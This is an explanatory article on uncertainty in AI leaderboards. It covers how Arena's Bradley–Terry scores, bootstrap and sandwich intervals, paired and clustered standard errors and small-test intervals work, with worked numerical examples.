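# Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for AI model leaderboards

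## How votes and test results become a ranking

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how well they perform. Some leaderboards rank models by their average result on the same fixed test. Others use votes from people who compare the models' answers. Both kinds rely on a limited amount of data, so a different batch of questions or voters would have produced slightly different scores and perhaps a different order among models with close scores.

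Arena is the best-known leaderboard built on votes. It opened as Chatbot Arena in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. It was called LMArena by 2024 and has been called Arena since 2026. On November 22, 2026, it ranked 427 models for everyday chat, using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. The fifteenth model had 1,493.

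Small gaps like these matter commercially. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers test several unreleased variants of a model on the platform before they publish one, so the scores can influence which variant they release. Buyers see the scores next to prices. In the November table, the median task cost 5 cents on Gemini 4 Carbon and 3 cents on Gemini 4 Argon. Whether Carbon is worth the extra 2 cents depends partly on whether its seven-point lead is real. There is some reason to doubt leads of this size, because Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can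 Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, changed the model in first place on an Arena dataset by removing two votes.

### From a vote to a table

A visitor to Arena types in a prompt on any subject, and the site shows answers from two models without naming them. The visitor can prefer either answer, call a tie or declare both bad. After the vote, the site names the models, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but those votes do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

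The platform asks voters to compare two answers instead of grading each one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that describes the platform's method, reasoned that a large crowd will not apply one grading standard consistently, but anyone can say which of two answers they like better. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, fewer than three per user. About 77% of the conversations were in English.

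The ranking uses only the names of the two models and the outcome from each vote. It has to account for the strength of each model's opponents, because simply dividing wins by battles would favor models that faced weak ones. The tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) gives the example of a player who wins only 15 of 50 matches but still deserves a high rating, because most of the wins came against top-20 opponents. Models on Arena do face different opponents, since Arena shows new and leading models more often than others.

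### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena's way is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor *i* a single number, its strength θᵢ, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If two sides have equal strength, each has a 50% chance of winning. If their strengths differ by 1, the stronger side has a 73% chance, which approaches 100% as the difference grows. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) presents the same model as a ratio: if πᵢ = exp(θᵢ), then *i* beats *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

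The ratio form shows how the model links competitors that have never met. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same rate. Under the model the odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time. This is how 427 AI models can be ranked in one table when most pairs have few or no direct comparisons. Assuming that the odds multiply is a strong assumption, because it rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

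Arena finds the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. In symbols, the search maximizes

Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over all votes, where p is the model's probability that the first competitor wins and y is 1 if it did win and 0 if it lost. With only two competitors the answer is immediate. If A wins 75 of 100 battles, the best-fitting difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.10. With many competitors a computer has to solve for all strengths at once, and the solution has a simple property: each model's predicted number of wins, summed over its battles, equals the number of wins it actually had.

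Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform chose that pair of models. The resulting score describes a contest in which all pairs meet equally often, even though the platform shows some pairs more often than others.

The formula uses only differences in strength, so adding the same constant to every θ doesn't change its result. The zero point therefore has to be set by convention. In the version that Huang and colleagues studied, Arena set it by fixing the score of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points. A score of 1,527 therefore has meaning only relative to the other scores in the table.

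**Ties.** The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss (y = ½ in the formula above). This rule was set out in the 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update from LMSYS, the research group where the platform began. Huang and colleagues describe the same rule in whole numbers, counting a win or loss as two matches with the same result and a tie as one win and one loss. Arena's older ranking script, a copy of which is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, treats "tie" and "both bad" votes the same way, so the ranking doesn't reflect whether the tied answers were both excellent or both useless.

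Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls scores together. Suppose A beats B 50 times, loses 30 times and ties 20 times. With ties split, A has 60% of the points, which is a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale. If the analyst drops the ties, A has 50 wins in 80, or 62.5%, and the lead grows to about 89 points. Arena publishes its table both ways. The top model has 1,526 points from 4,273 votes with ties included, and 1,550 points from 3,309 votes without them. The first eight places go to the same developers in the same order in both tables, but an Anthropic model climbs from eleventh to ninth when ties are excluded.

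People often call Arena's scores "Elo ratings", after the chess system that the platform used in its first months. Elo ratings change after every game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't change, yet replaying the same votes in reverse order produced substantially different Elo ratings. LMSYS therefore switched in December 2023 to the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each AI model's strength as constant and uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

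### The 400-point scale

Bradley–Terry strengths are small decimals. To make them look like chess ratings, Arena stretches them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The chance that one model beats another is then

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

One unit of θ equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. The following table converts some gaps into expected win rates. A "win rate" here is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

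| Gap in Arena score | Expected win rate of the higher model | Where such a gap occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | |
| 7 points | 51.0% | First and second place, November 2026 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | |
| 34 points | 54.9% | First and fifteenth place, November 2026 |
| 87 points | 62.3% | First and second place, May 2023 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | |
| 400 points | 90.9% | |

The 2023 figure comes from the platform's first table, published in LMSYS's launch post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). That table ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes, and its leader, Vicuna-13B, was expected to win more than 60% of battles against the runner-up. In November 2026, the leader was expected to win only about 55% of battles against the model in fifteenth place. Arena now has far more data, but the differences it has to measure are also much smaller.

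Huang and colleagues give the score as 400 times θ plus a constant, with θ defined by the natural exponential, as in the Bradley–Terry formula above. Arena gives the same conversion in a post on extensions of its score. Taken literally, a 400-point lead would mean odds of only 2.7 to 1, or a win rate of 73%. But the older script multiplies the regression inputs by the natural logarithm of 10 before fitting, so the coefficients it later multiplies by 400 are already in base 10. LMSYS's launch post also specifies a base-10 curve. The error in the published formula doesn't affect any model's rank, but it would make gaps look much less meaningful than they are.

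### Leaderboards built on fixed tests

On a fixed test the arithmetic is simpler. Every model answers the same *n* questions, a program or a judge marks each answer, and the score is the average mark:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If each answer is marked 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the score is the percentage correct. Well-known tests of this kind include MMLU (general knowledge), GSM-8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Chiang and colleagues say such tests are popular because they are cheap and easy to repeat. They object that the questions leave little room for open-ended use, that many real tasks have no single correct answer, and that fixed questions can leak into the data on which developers train later models. MT-Bench combines features of tests and votes, since it has a fixed list of open-ended questions but uses judges' preferences to mark the answers.

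Several differences between tests and Arena matter for the statistics. A model's test score doesn't depend on other models, but its Arena score depends on the results of everyone else in the table and can change when a new competitor arrives. All models face the same test questions, so an analyst can compare two of them question by question, whereas each Arena prompt normally reaches only two models. Arena also keeps collecting votes, while the number of questions on a test stays fixed. Chance affects test scores through the choice of questions, and Arena scores through who happened to visit, what they asked and which models they were assigned.

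### Estimates and their error

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 520 heads. The 52% is an *estimate* of the coin's true chance of landing heads, which nobody can observe directly. Another 1,000 flips would give a somewhat different estimate. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such estimates and the true value, here about 1.6 percentage points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many flips.

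A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 48.9% to 55.1%. The 95% describes the procedure. If many people each flipped the coin 1,000 times and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. This interval includes 50%, so the data are compatible with a fair coin.

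The *bootstrap* gives a similar range without a formula. It works like writing the 1,000 results on slips of paper, then drawing a slip at random, noting it and putting it back, 1,000 times. Some slips will come up more than once and others never, so the share of heads will differ a little from 52%. After many rounds of 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the shares serves as the interval. The method is useful for leaderboards because it also works for complicated calculations. Scale AI, which runs its own leaderboards, redraws its comparisons perhaps 1,000 times and recomputes every model's rating each time.

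Anyone building a leaderboard has to specify the *target population*, meaning the prompts, users and comparisons that the ranking is supposed to describe. This choice can matter more than sampling error. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those are leads of roughly 585 and 23 points. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be noise. Any overall score for the two models therefore depends on how many people ask about Python and how many ask about films.

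The coin also helps explain the size of the margins in Arena's table. Suppose a model is evenly matched with its opponents and has 4,273 votes, as many as the leader in the table with ties. If each vote were a coin flip, the 95% margin on the model's win rate would be 1.5 percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Arena points, so the margin on the score should be about 10 points, which matches the ±10 in Arena's table. (If the scale really were 400 times the natural-log strength, the margin would be about 24.) This calculation is rough because it ignores ties and treats the opponents' strengths as known. By the same calculation, a seven-point lead corresponds to a coin that lands heads 51.0% of the time, and it takes about 9,500 flips for the margin to become as narrow as the lead. A two-point lead requires about 116,000 flips.

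## Confidence intervals for a model's score

The coin calculation treated the opponents' strengths as known. Arena has to estimate those strengths too, from the same votes, and an error in one model's estimated strength affects the scores of the models it was compared with. Arena has used two methods to calculate intervals that account for all these errors together. The bootstrap repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the votes, and the sandwich standard error gives nearly the same interval using a formula.

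### The bootstrap for a vote-based ranking

For a dataset of N votes, the bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw N votes at random from the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the redrawn votes and record every model's score.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, usually 100 to 1,000.
4. Sort each model's recorded scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of its 95% interval.

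Suppose two models, Red and Blue, have met 1,000 times, and Red won 520 votes to Blue's 480. With only two models, the gap in Arena points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of Red's wins to Blue's, which is 13.9 for the original votes. One bootstrap redraw of the votes might contain 507 wins for Red and another 534. In about 95% of redraws, Red gets between 489 and 551 wins, so the bootstrap interval for the gap runs from −7.6 to 35.6 points. The interval includes zero, so Blue could be as good as Red or slightly better.

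With many models the procedure is the same but much slower. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, describes a version of the platform's public code that made 100 redraws from about 1.7 million votes on 138 models. It used the median of the 100 scores as the published score and their percentiles as the error bars, and it took over 19 minutes. (With only 100 redraws, the lower end of an interval depends on the two or three lowest scores, so it would move somewhat if the code ran again with different random numbers.)

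Clayton cut the time to 8 seconds, mostly by using the repetition in the data. The 1.7 million votes contained only about 22,000 distinct combinations of two models and an outcome. A redraw changes only how often each combination occurs, so the computer can draw the counts directly. His first attempt redrew from the list of 22,000 combinations and gave very different results from the original method, because each draw kept or dropped all identical votes as a block, although people had cast them separately.

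Handling ties can introduce a similar error. The older code entered every vote twice to accommodate ties, and it made the copies after resampling. Copying the votes first and then resampling 2N rows would treat the data as if it contained twice as many votes, making the intervals up to 30% too narrow.

When a model has very few votes, a redraw may by chance contain no losses for it. No finite strength then fits the data best, because a higher one always fits better. A small penalty on large strengths prevents this, and Arena includes one in its extended version of the Bradley–Terry model.

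### The sandwich standard error

The formula comes from asking how far the fitted strengths move when the votes change a little. For each vote *t*, let xₜ be a list with one entry per model: +1 for the first model in the battle, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Let pₜ be the predicted chance that the first model wins, and yₜ the actual result. Fitting the model means minimizing a total loss, which is the sum from the previous section with its sign reversed. The slope of one vote's loss is

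gₜ = (pₜ − yₜ) xₜ

For each vote, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to either model's score is proportional to the prediction error. At the fitted scores, θ̂, each model's slopes sum to zero over all votes.

Now let θ* be the strengths that an unlimited number of votes would give. In a finite sample the slopes at θ* don't quite cancel. Their sum, S, is random noise that averages zero over repeated samples. Moving from θ* to θ̂ changes the sum of the slopes by about H(θ̂ − θ*), where H is the curvature of the loss, meaning the rate at which the slopes change. Since this move has to bring the sum to zero,

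θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ S

The error in the strengths is thus the noise in the slopes multiplied by H⁻¹. Variances involve squares, so H⁻¹ enters twice, once on each side of the noise:

Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ B H⁻¹

H = Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) xₜxₜᵀ

B = Σ (yₜ − pₜ)² xₜxₜᵀ

The name "sandwich" comes from the two slices of H⁻¹ around B. H measures how firmly the votes pin down the strengths, and B measures how widely the results scatter around the predictions. The diagonal of H⁻¹BH⁻¹ contains one variance per model, and the square root of each is that model's standard error. (H has an inverse only after the analyst fixes the zero point of the scale, for example by holding one model's strength constant.)

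If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the squared miss (yₜ − pₜ)² averages pₜ(1 − pₜ). B then equals H apart from chance, and the formula reduces to H⁻¹, the textbook variance. If the model is only roughly right, B and H differ, and H⁻¹ alone is the wrong variance. The sandwich formula remains valid because B uses the misses that occurred. The derivation requires many independent votes and slopes that average zero at θ*, which they do because θ* is by definition the lowest point of the expected loss. It does not require pₜ to be the true chance of a win. LMSYS relied on this result in its 2024 paper, citing Huber (1967) and White (1982).

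Ties can make the two formulas give different margins. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the fitted win rate is 60%, so H is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. A tie counts as ½, which is close to the predicted 0.6, so ties add almost nothing to the scatter and B is 19. The textbook formula gives a 95% margin of about 70 Arena points, while the sandwich gives about 62. The narrower margin is correct here because results vary less when many battles end in ties than when every battle is a win or a loss.

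The sandwich formula corrects the interval but doesn't fix the statistical model. If three AI models beat one another in a cycle, the formula still gives a valid interval for the best-fitting strengths, but the win rates those strengths predict for the three pairs will be wrong.

### A worked example

For Red and Blue the matrices shrink to single numbers. Hold Blue's strength at zero, so that θ is Red's lead:

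- The fitted lead is ln(520/480) = 0.0800.
- H = 1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 249.6.
- B = 520 × 0.48² + 480 × 0.52² = 249.6.
- The variance is 249.6 / 249.6² = 0.00401, and the standard error is its square root, 0.0633.

Multiplying by 173.7 converts these to Arena points, which gives a lead of 13.9 with a standard error of 11.0. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 21.6 points, so the interval runs from −7.6 to 35.5. The bootstrap gave −7.6 to 35.6.

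H and B both grow in proportion to the number of votes, so the variance shrinks in proportion. As with the coin, halving the margin takes four times the votes:

| Votes (52% for Red) | Lead | 95% margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 21.6 | −7.6 to 35.5 |
| 4,000 | 13.9 | 10.8 | 3.1 to 24.7 |
| 16,000 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 8.5 to 19.3 |

At the same 52% share, the interval stops including zero at about 2,400 votes.

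### How Arena's intervals changed

In the platform's original Elo ratings, a constant called K set how far each battle could move a score. A larger K lets new models rise faster but makes ratings fluctuate more. The US Chess Federation reduces K as a player completes more games, but LMSYS found no single value that suited its platform. Ratings of this kind never converge, however many votes arrive.

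LMSYS's first remedy was to shuffle the votes into 1,000 orders and compute Elo ratings for each. Combining the runs gave stable scores. LMSYS also used the spread of the runs as its confidence intervals, but wrote in December 2023 that these had been too wide. Each run depended heavily on the votes that happened to come last, and the spread included that noise even though the combined score didn't. Shuffling also couldn't measure sampling error, because every run contained the same votes. A Bradley–Terry fit, which ignores order, would give identical scores in all 1,000 runs and an interval of zero width.

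When Chatbot Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, it also adopted a proper bootstrap for its confidence intervals. By then it had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. Average scores and ranks hardly changed, but the intervals now reflected how much data each model had. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so the interval for PPLX-7B-Online, with 1,041 votes, should be about four times as wide as the one for GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, with 15,974.

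Because the new model assumes fixed strengths, LMSYS also stopped pooling different versions of the same product. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201, 49 points above the June version's 1,152. LMSYS wasn't sure whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed.

The 2024 paper compared the sandwich with a "pivot" bootstrap, which mirrors the redrawn scores around the original estimate before reading off the percentiles. One test replayed 213,576 real votes and compared the intervals from smaller samples with the scores from the full dataset. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and slightly narrower than the bootstrap's in large ones. Both methods' intervals contained the full-data scores every time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, partly because LMSYS had widened the intervals to hold for all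 models at once. LMSYS also noted that the full-data scores are a less meaningful target than known true strengths.

The other test used simulated votes, for which the true strengths are known. LMSYS drew each model's strength from a U-shaped distribution between 0 and 1, generated votes, and repeated this 20 times for various numbers of votes and models. The ordinary intervals contained the true strengths at about the intended rate for any number of models, but grew wider as models were added. The two methods gave intervals of almost identical width, and other settings of the distribution gave similar results.

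Twenty trials could be too few to detect a modest shortfall in coverage. For any one model, the measured success rate of an interval that truly works 95% of the time will vary by about five percentage points from one set of 20 trials to the next. The simulated strengths also spanned at most 174 Arena points. The simulation does support LMSYS's claim that the two methods are nearly interchangeable. LMSYS chose the sandwich method because its intervals were smaller in large samples.

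The public code still used the bootstrap when Clayton accelerated it, on about seven times as many votes as the paper had. LMArena later replaced that code with Arena-Rank, an open-source Python package that computes the intervals from a closed-form formula. LMArena reported that Arena-Rank runs more than 30 times faster than the old code. Only part of that speedup comes from dropping the bootstrap, because the package also uses JAX, a library that compiles numerical code to run faster.

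Sample output from LMArena's *Arena-Rank* shows the last step of the calculation. On a public dataset of about 140,000 votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85. Multiplying the square root of the variance, 3.29, by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.46 points and the interval in the output, 1,117.61 to 1,130.53. A preview version of the same model has a variance of 65.67 and a margin of 15.9 points. LMArena derives its published ranges of ranks from these score intervals.

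### Standard errors for fixed tests

A test score is an average, so its standard error is much simpler. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early statement of these methods for language models, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error of the average score s̄ on *n* questions is then

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error becomes √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ). A model that answers 350 of 500 questions correctly has a score of 70%, a standard error of 2.0 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of 4.0 points. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages. He also warns against using the right-or-wrong formula when answers can earn partial credit, because it overstates the standard error. Meta made this mistake in its report on the Llama 3 models.

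A reader has to check what a published error bar represents. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, most error bars that AI developers plot extend one standard error in each direction. Such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is nearly twice as long.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

For two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). But models on a fixed test answer the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores question by question, dᵢ = s_A,i − s_B,i, and taking the standard error of the average difference:

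SE_paired = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

Suppose model A gets 350 of 500 questions right and model B gets 330, with this overlap:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 300 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 120 |

Model A leads by four percentage points. If the analyst ignores the pairing, the 95% margin is 5.8 points and the lead could be due to chance. With pairing, the 420 questions on which the models agree contribute almost nothing to the error, so the margin falls to 3.5 points and the interval no longer includes zero.

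When two models' scores vary equally from question to question, pairing their scores by question multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that the variance falls by a third, but his starting numbers give a reduction of one half. Because of this error, he calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. The corrected variance gives about 730.

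Part of the remaining error arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces this part. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller finds that four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, and that repeats can remove at most two thirds of it. He advises against making the model less random instead, since this changes the behavior under test. It can also increase the variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

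The two techniques work best together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference on the 164-question HumanEval test has to be before it counts as significant at the usual 5% level:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 12 points |
| Separate scores, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired scores, one answer per question | 8 points |
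| Paired scores, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps so much after pairing because pairing removes most of the variation between questions. Across many tests, Wang found that randomness in the answers usually accounts for the larger part of the remaining variation.

A paired error is hard to show on a leaderboard, though, because it describes two models and each row describes only one. The error can be small between two similar models and large between either of them and a third, so one error bar per model can't be right for every comparison. In practice, Wang found that such large differences were uncommon. When each model answers each question once, the paired standard error is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ). For models A and B above, this approximation gives 2.0 points, and the exact calculation gives 1.8. A reader can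 therefore use a published score and the number of questions to estimate whether a lead is likely to be real, without seeing the individual answers.

### Intervals for small tests

All the intervals for test scores described so far assume that averages follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. Many current tests are small. MLE-bench has 75 competitions, a round of the AIME mathematics contest has 15 problems, and some categories of FrontierMath have fewer than three (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

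The formula fails most visibly when a model answers every question correctly. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The bootstrap fails too, because every resample contains only correct answers. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and intervals extending past 100% in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question AIME round.

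They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every true accuracy θ that is compatible with the observed accuracy θ̂, using the standard error that θ itself would imply:

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √( θ(1 − θ) / N )

Solving this for θ gives the two ends. The other alternative is Bayesian. It starts by treating all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S correct answers out of N, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and its middle 95% is the interval. For a 20-question test the methods give:

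| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve formula | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 75% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 70% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |

To measure how often each method's intervals contain the true accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated the experiment five times. At 100 questions, the bell-curve formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula and the bootstrap both had worse coverage on smaller tests, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended rate at every size.

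The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same even distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian method's coverage generally remained at least as good as the bell-curve formula's. The Wilson interval did well without this assumption, so it is easier to defend for a single score.

On a 100-question test, a bell-curve interval labeled 95% contains the model's true score 92.5% of the time, which is a modest shortfall. The shortfall is more serious on a test of 15 or 20 questions, and for models with nearly perfect scores, which are often at the top of a leaderboard.

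Small tests also complicate paired comparisons. In the simulations, intervals from the usual paired formula and the bootstrap contained the true difference much less often than stated. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the two accuracies and their correlation together. Treating the two scores as independent is simpler and acceptable, but it gives wider intervals. For results from several tests of unequal length, HiBayES, a Bayesian method from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates a model's performance on each test and overall without padding the short tests or trimming the long ones.

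## What a score's confidence interval leaves out

Red's 13.9-point lead over Blue had a 95% interval from −7.6 to 35.5 points. That range shows how far the lead might move if the same kind of visitors independently cast another 1,000 votes using the same kind of prompts. It doesn't account for a few people casting many of the votes, a developer testing ten versions of Red and publishing the best score, or a reader whose prompts are very different from the visitors'. Collecting more votes narrows the interval but doesn't necessarily reduce these other errors.

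### Votes and questions that come in groups

Suppose Red's 520 votes and Blue's 480 came from 100 people who voted ten times each. Seventy of them chose Red seven times out of ten, and the other thirty chose Red only once. After a few votes a person's taste is fairly predictable, so their tenth vote adds less information than a new person's first. The vote count also depends heavily on who visited. If 75 of the 100 people had favored Red instead of 70, Red would have received 30 more votes.

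The *clustered standard error* allows for this. Miller gives the formula for test questions that come in groups, but it works equally well for votes:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of separate results *i* and *j* from the same cluster, such as two votes by one person. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

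By hand it is easier to add up the deviations within each cluster, square the totals and then combine them. At the overall rate of 52%, each person would cast 5.2 votes for Red. A fan is 1.8 votes above that figure and everyone else is 4.2 below, so

SE_clustered = √(70 × 1.8² + 30 × 4.2²) / 1,000 = 2.7 percentage points

The ordinary standard error is 1.6. The 95% margin grows from 21.6 to 37.5 Arena points, so the 1,000 votes contain about as much information as 330 votes from different people.

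The sandwich formula needs the same correction, so the analyst sums the slopes gₜ within each cluster and then squares the sums to form B. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates tests for AI judges, uses this version because all its judges assess the same pairs of conversations, and one ambiguous pair can mislead many judges at once. In a bootstrap, the analyst resamples whole users, keeping each user's votes together.

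Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests, using Anthropic's models:

| Test | What forms a cluster | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one question | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

By this measure, DROP's 9,622 questions provide only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

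The size of the problem is harder to judge for Arena. The intervals in the 2024 paper by LMSYS treat every vote as independent, although the dataset had an average of 2.7 votes per user. If all users voted about that often, and the correlation between one user's votes were 0.1, clustering would raise the standard error by only 8%. But the average doesn't show how often the heaviest users vote, and someone who votes 50 times adds 2,450 terms to the sum in the clustered formula, compared with two for someone who votes twice.

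Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) leave the same gap in *What Wins a Vote?*, their analysis of Compar:IA, a voting platform run by the French government. Their main intervals come from resampling individual battles, which they acknowledge can't account for people who vote repeatedly. They also resampled whole weeks to check for changes over time, but they don't consider this a substitute for grouping votes by user.

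### Choosing the unit

There are often several ways to group the data. A test question belongs to a subject, and the same question can appear in many wordings. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, showed how much the choice of grouping matters on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Their data covered 15 models and 100 variants of the prompt. They drew 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, which gave 570,000 right-or-wrong marks per model.

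They then compared every pair of models three times, changing only the sampling unit. The average gap between two models was the same each time, but the uncertainty was not:

| Sampling unit | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Intervals separate all 15 models |
| Prompt variant | 100 | Nearly the same as for single answers |
| Subject | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

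The overlap in the last row occurs because the gaps between models vary much more from subject to subject than from one wording to another. Having fewer units doesn't explain it, since the results stayed consistent when Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the prompt analysis with only 57 randomly chosen variants.

Suppose one model leads another by one percentage point on average. The two models' marks differ on 30% of answers, and the lead has a standard deviation of six points across subjects. The 95% margin on the lead is 0.14 points if the units are single answers, but 1.6 points if the units are subjects. The second margin is larger than the lead, so the lead could be due to the choice of subjects.

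The right unit depends on the claim. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend subjects for generalizing to new subjects, and say that treating each answer as a unit describes only the evaluation set. One could object that nobody drew MMLU's 57 subjects at random, and that some readers care about exactly these subjects. Those readers would still want to allow for different questions. The 570,000 answers come from 5,700 questions, each asked in 100 wordings. If the wording made no difference, treating all the answers as independent would make the intervals ten times too narrow. The natural unit for these readers is the question, with the subjects held fixed, but Neuhof and Benjamini used questions as units only within single subjects.

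In the single-subject results, the models fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge but were almost indistinguishable in virology. By Neuhof and Benjamini's criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects barely separated the models. A statistically clear lead can also be too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only leads of more than two percentage points, the models' intervals overlapped whichever unit the analysis used.

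### Unequal choice of pairs

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 to measure how unevenly Arena shows its models. Google's most frequently shown model appeared in 34% of the sampled battles on its busiest day, as did OpenAI's, while the startup Reka's peaked at 3.3%. Earlier votes can also affect which models are paired. LMSYS's 2024 paper describes a rule that favors pairs for which one more vote would narrow the interval most.

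If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, unequal sampling would affect only the precision of the scores, because the same strengths would explain every pair's results. When the model is only approximately right, different pairs imply slightly different strengths, and the fitted scores are a compromise weighted toward the pairs with the most votes.

Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. (Under Bradley–Terry, the first and last of these rates would mean that A beats C 74% of the time.) If all three pairs meet equally often, B comes first, 12 points ahead of A, because it does so well against C. If A meets B ten times as often as either meets C, A comes first, 28 points ahead of B. These are the scores an unlimited number of votes would give, so a larger sample wouldn't make the two rankings agree. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026),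 in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, point out more generally that different sampling policies can produce different rankings from the same human preferences, however large the sample.

The inverse-probability weighting from LMSYS's 2024 paper corrects this by dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability that the platform chose that pair at the time. In the example, votes between A and B are ten times as common, but each now counts a tenth as much, so B's 12-point lead returns.

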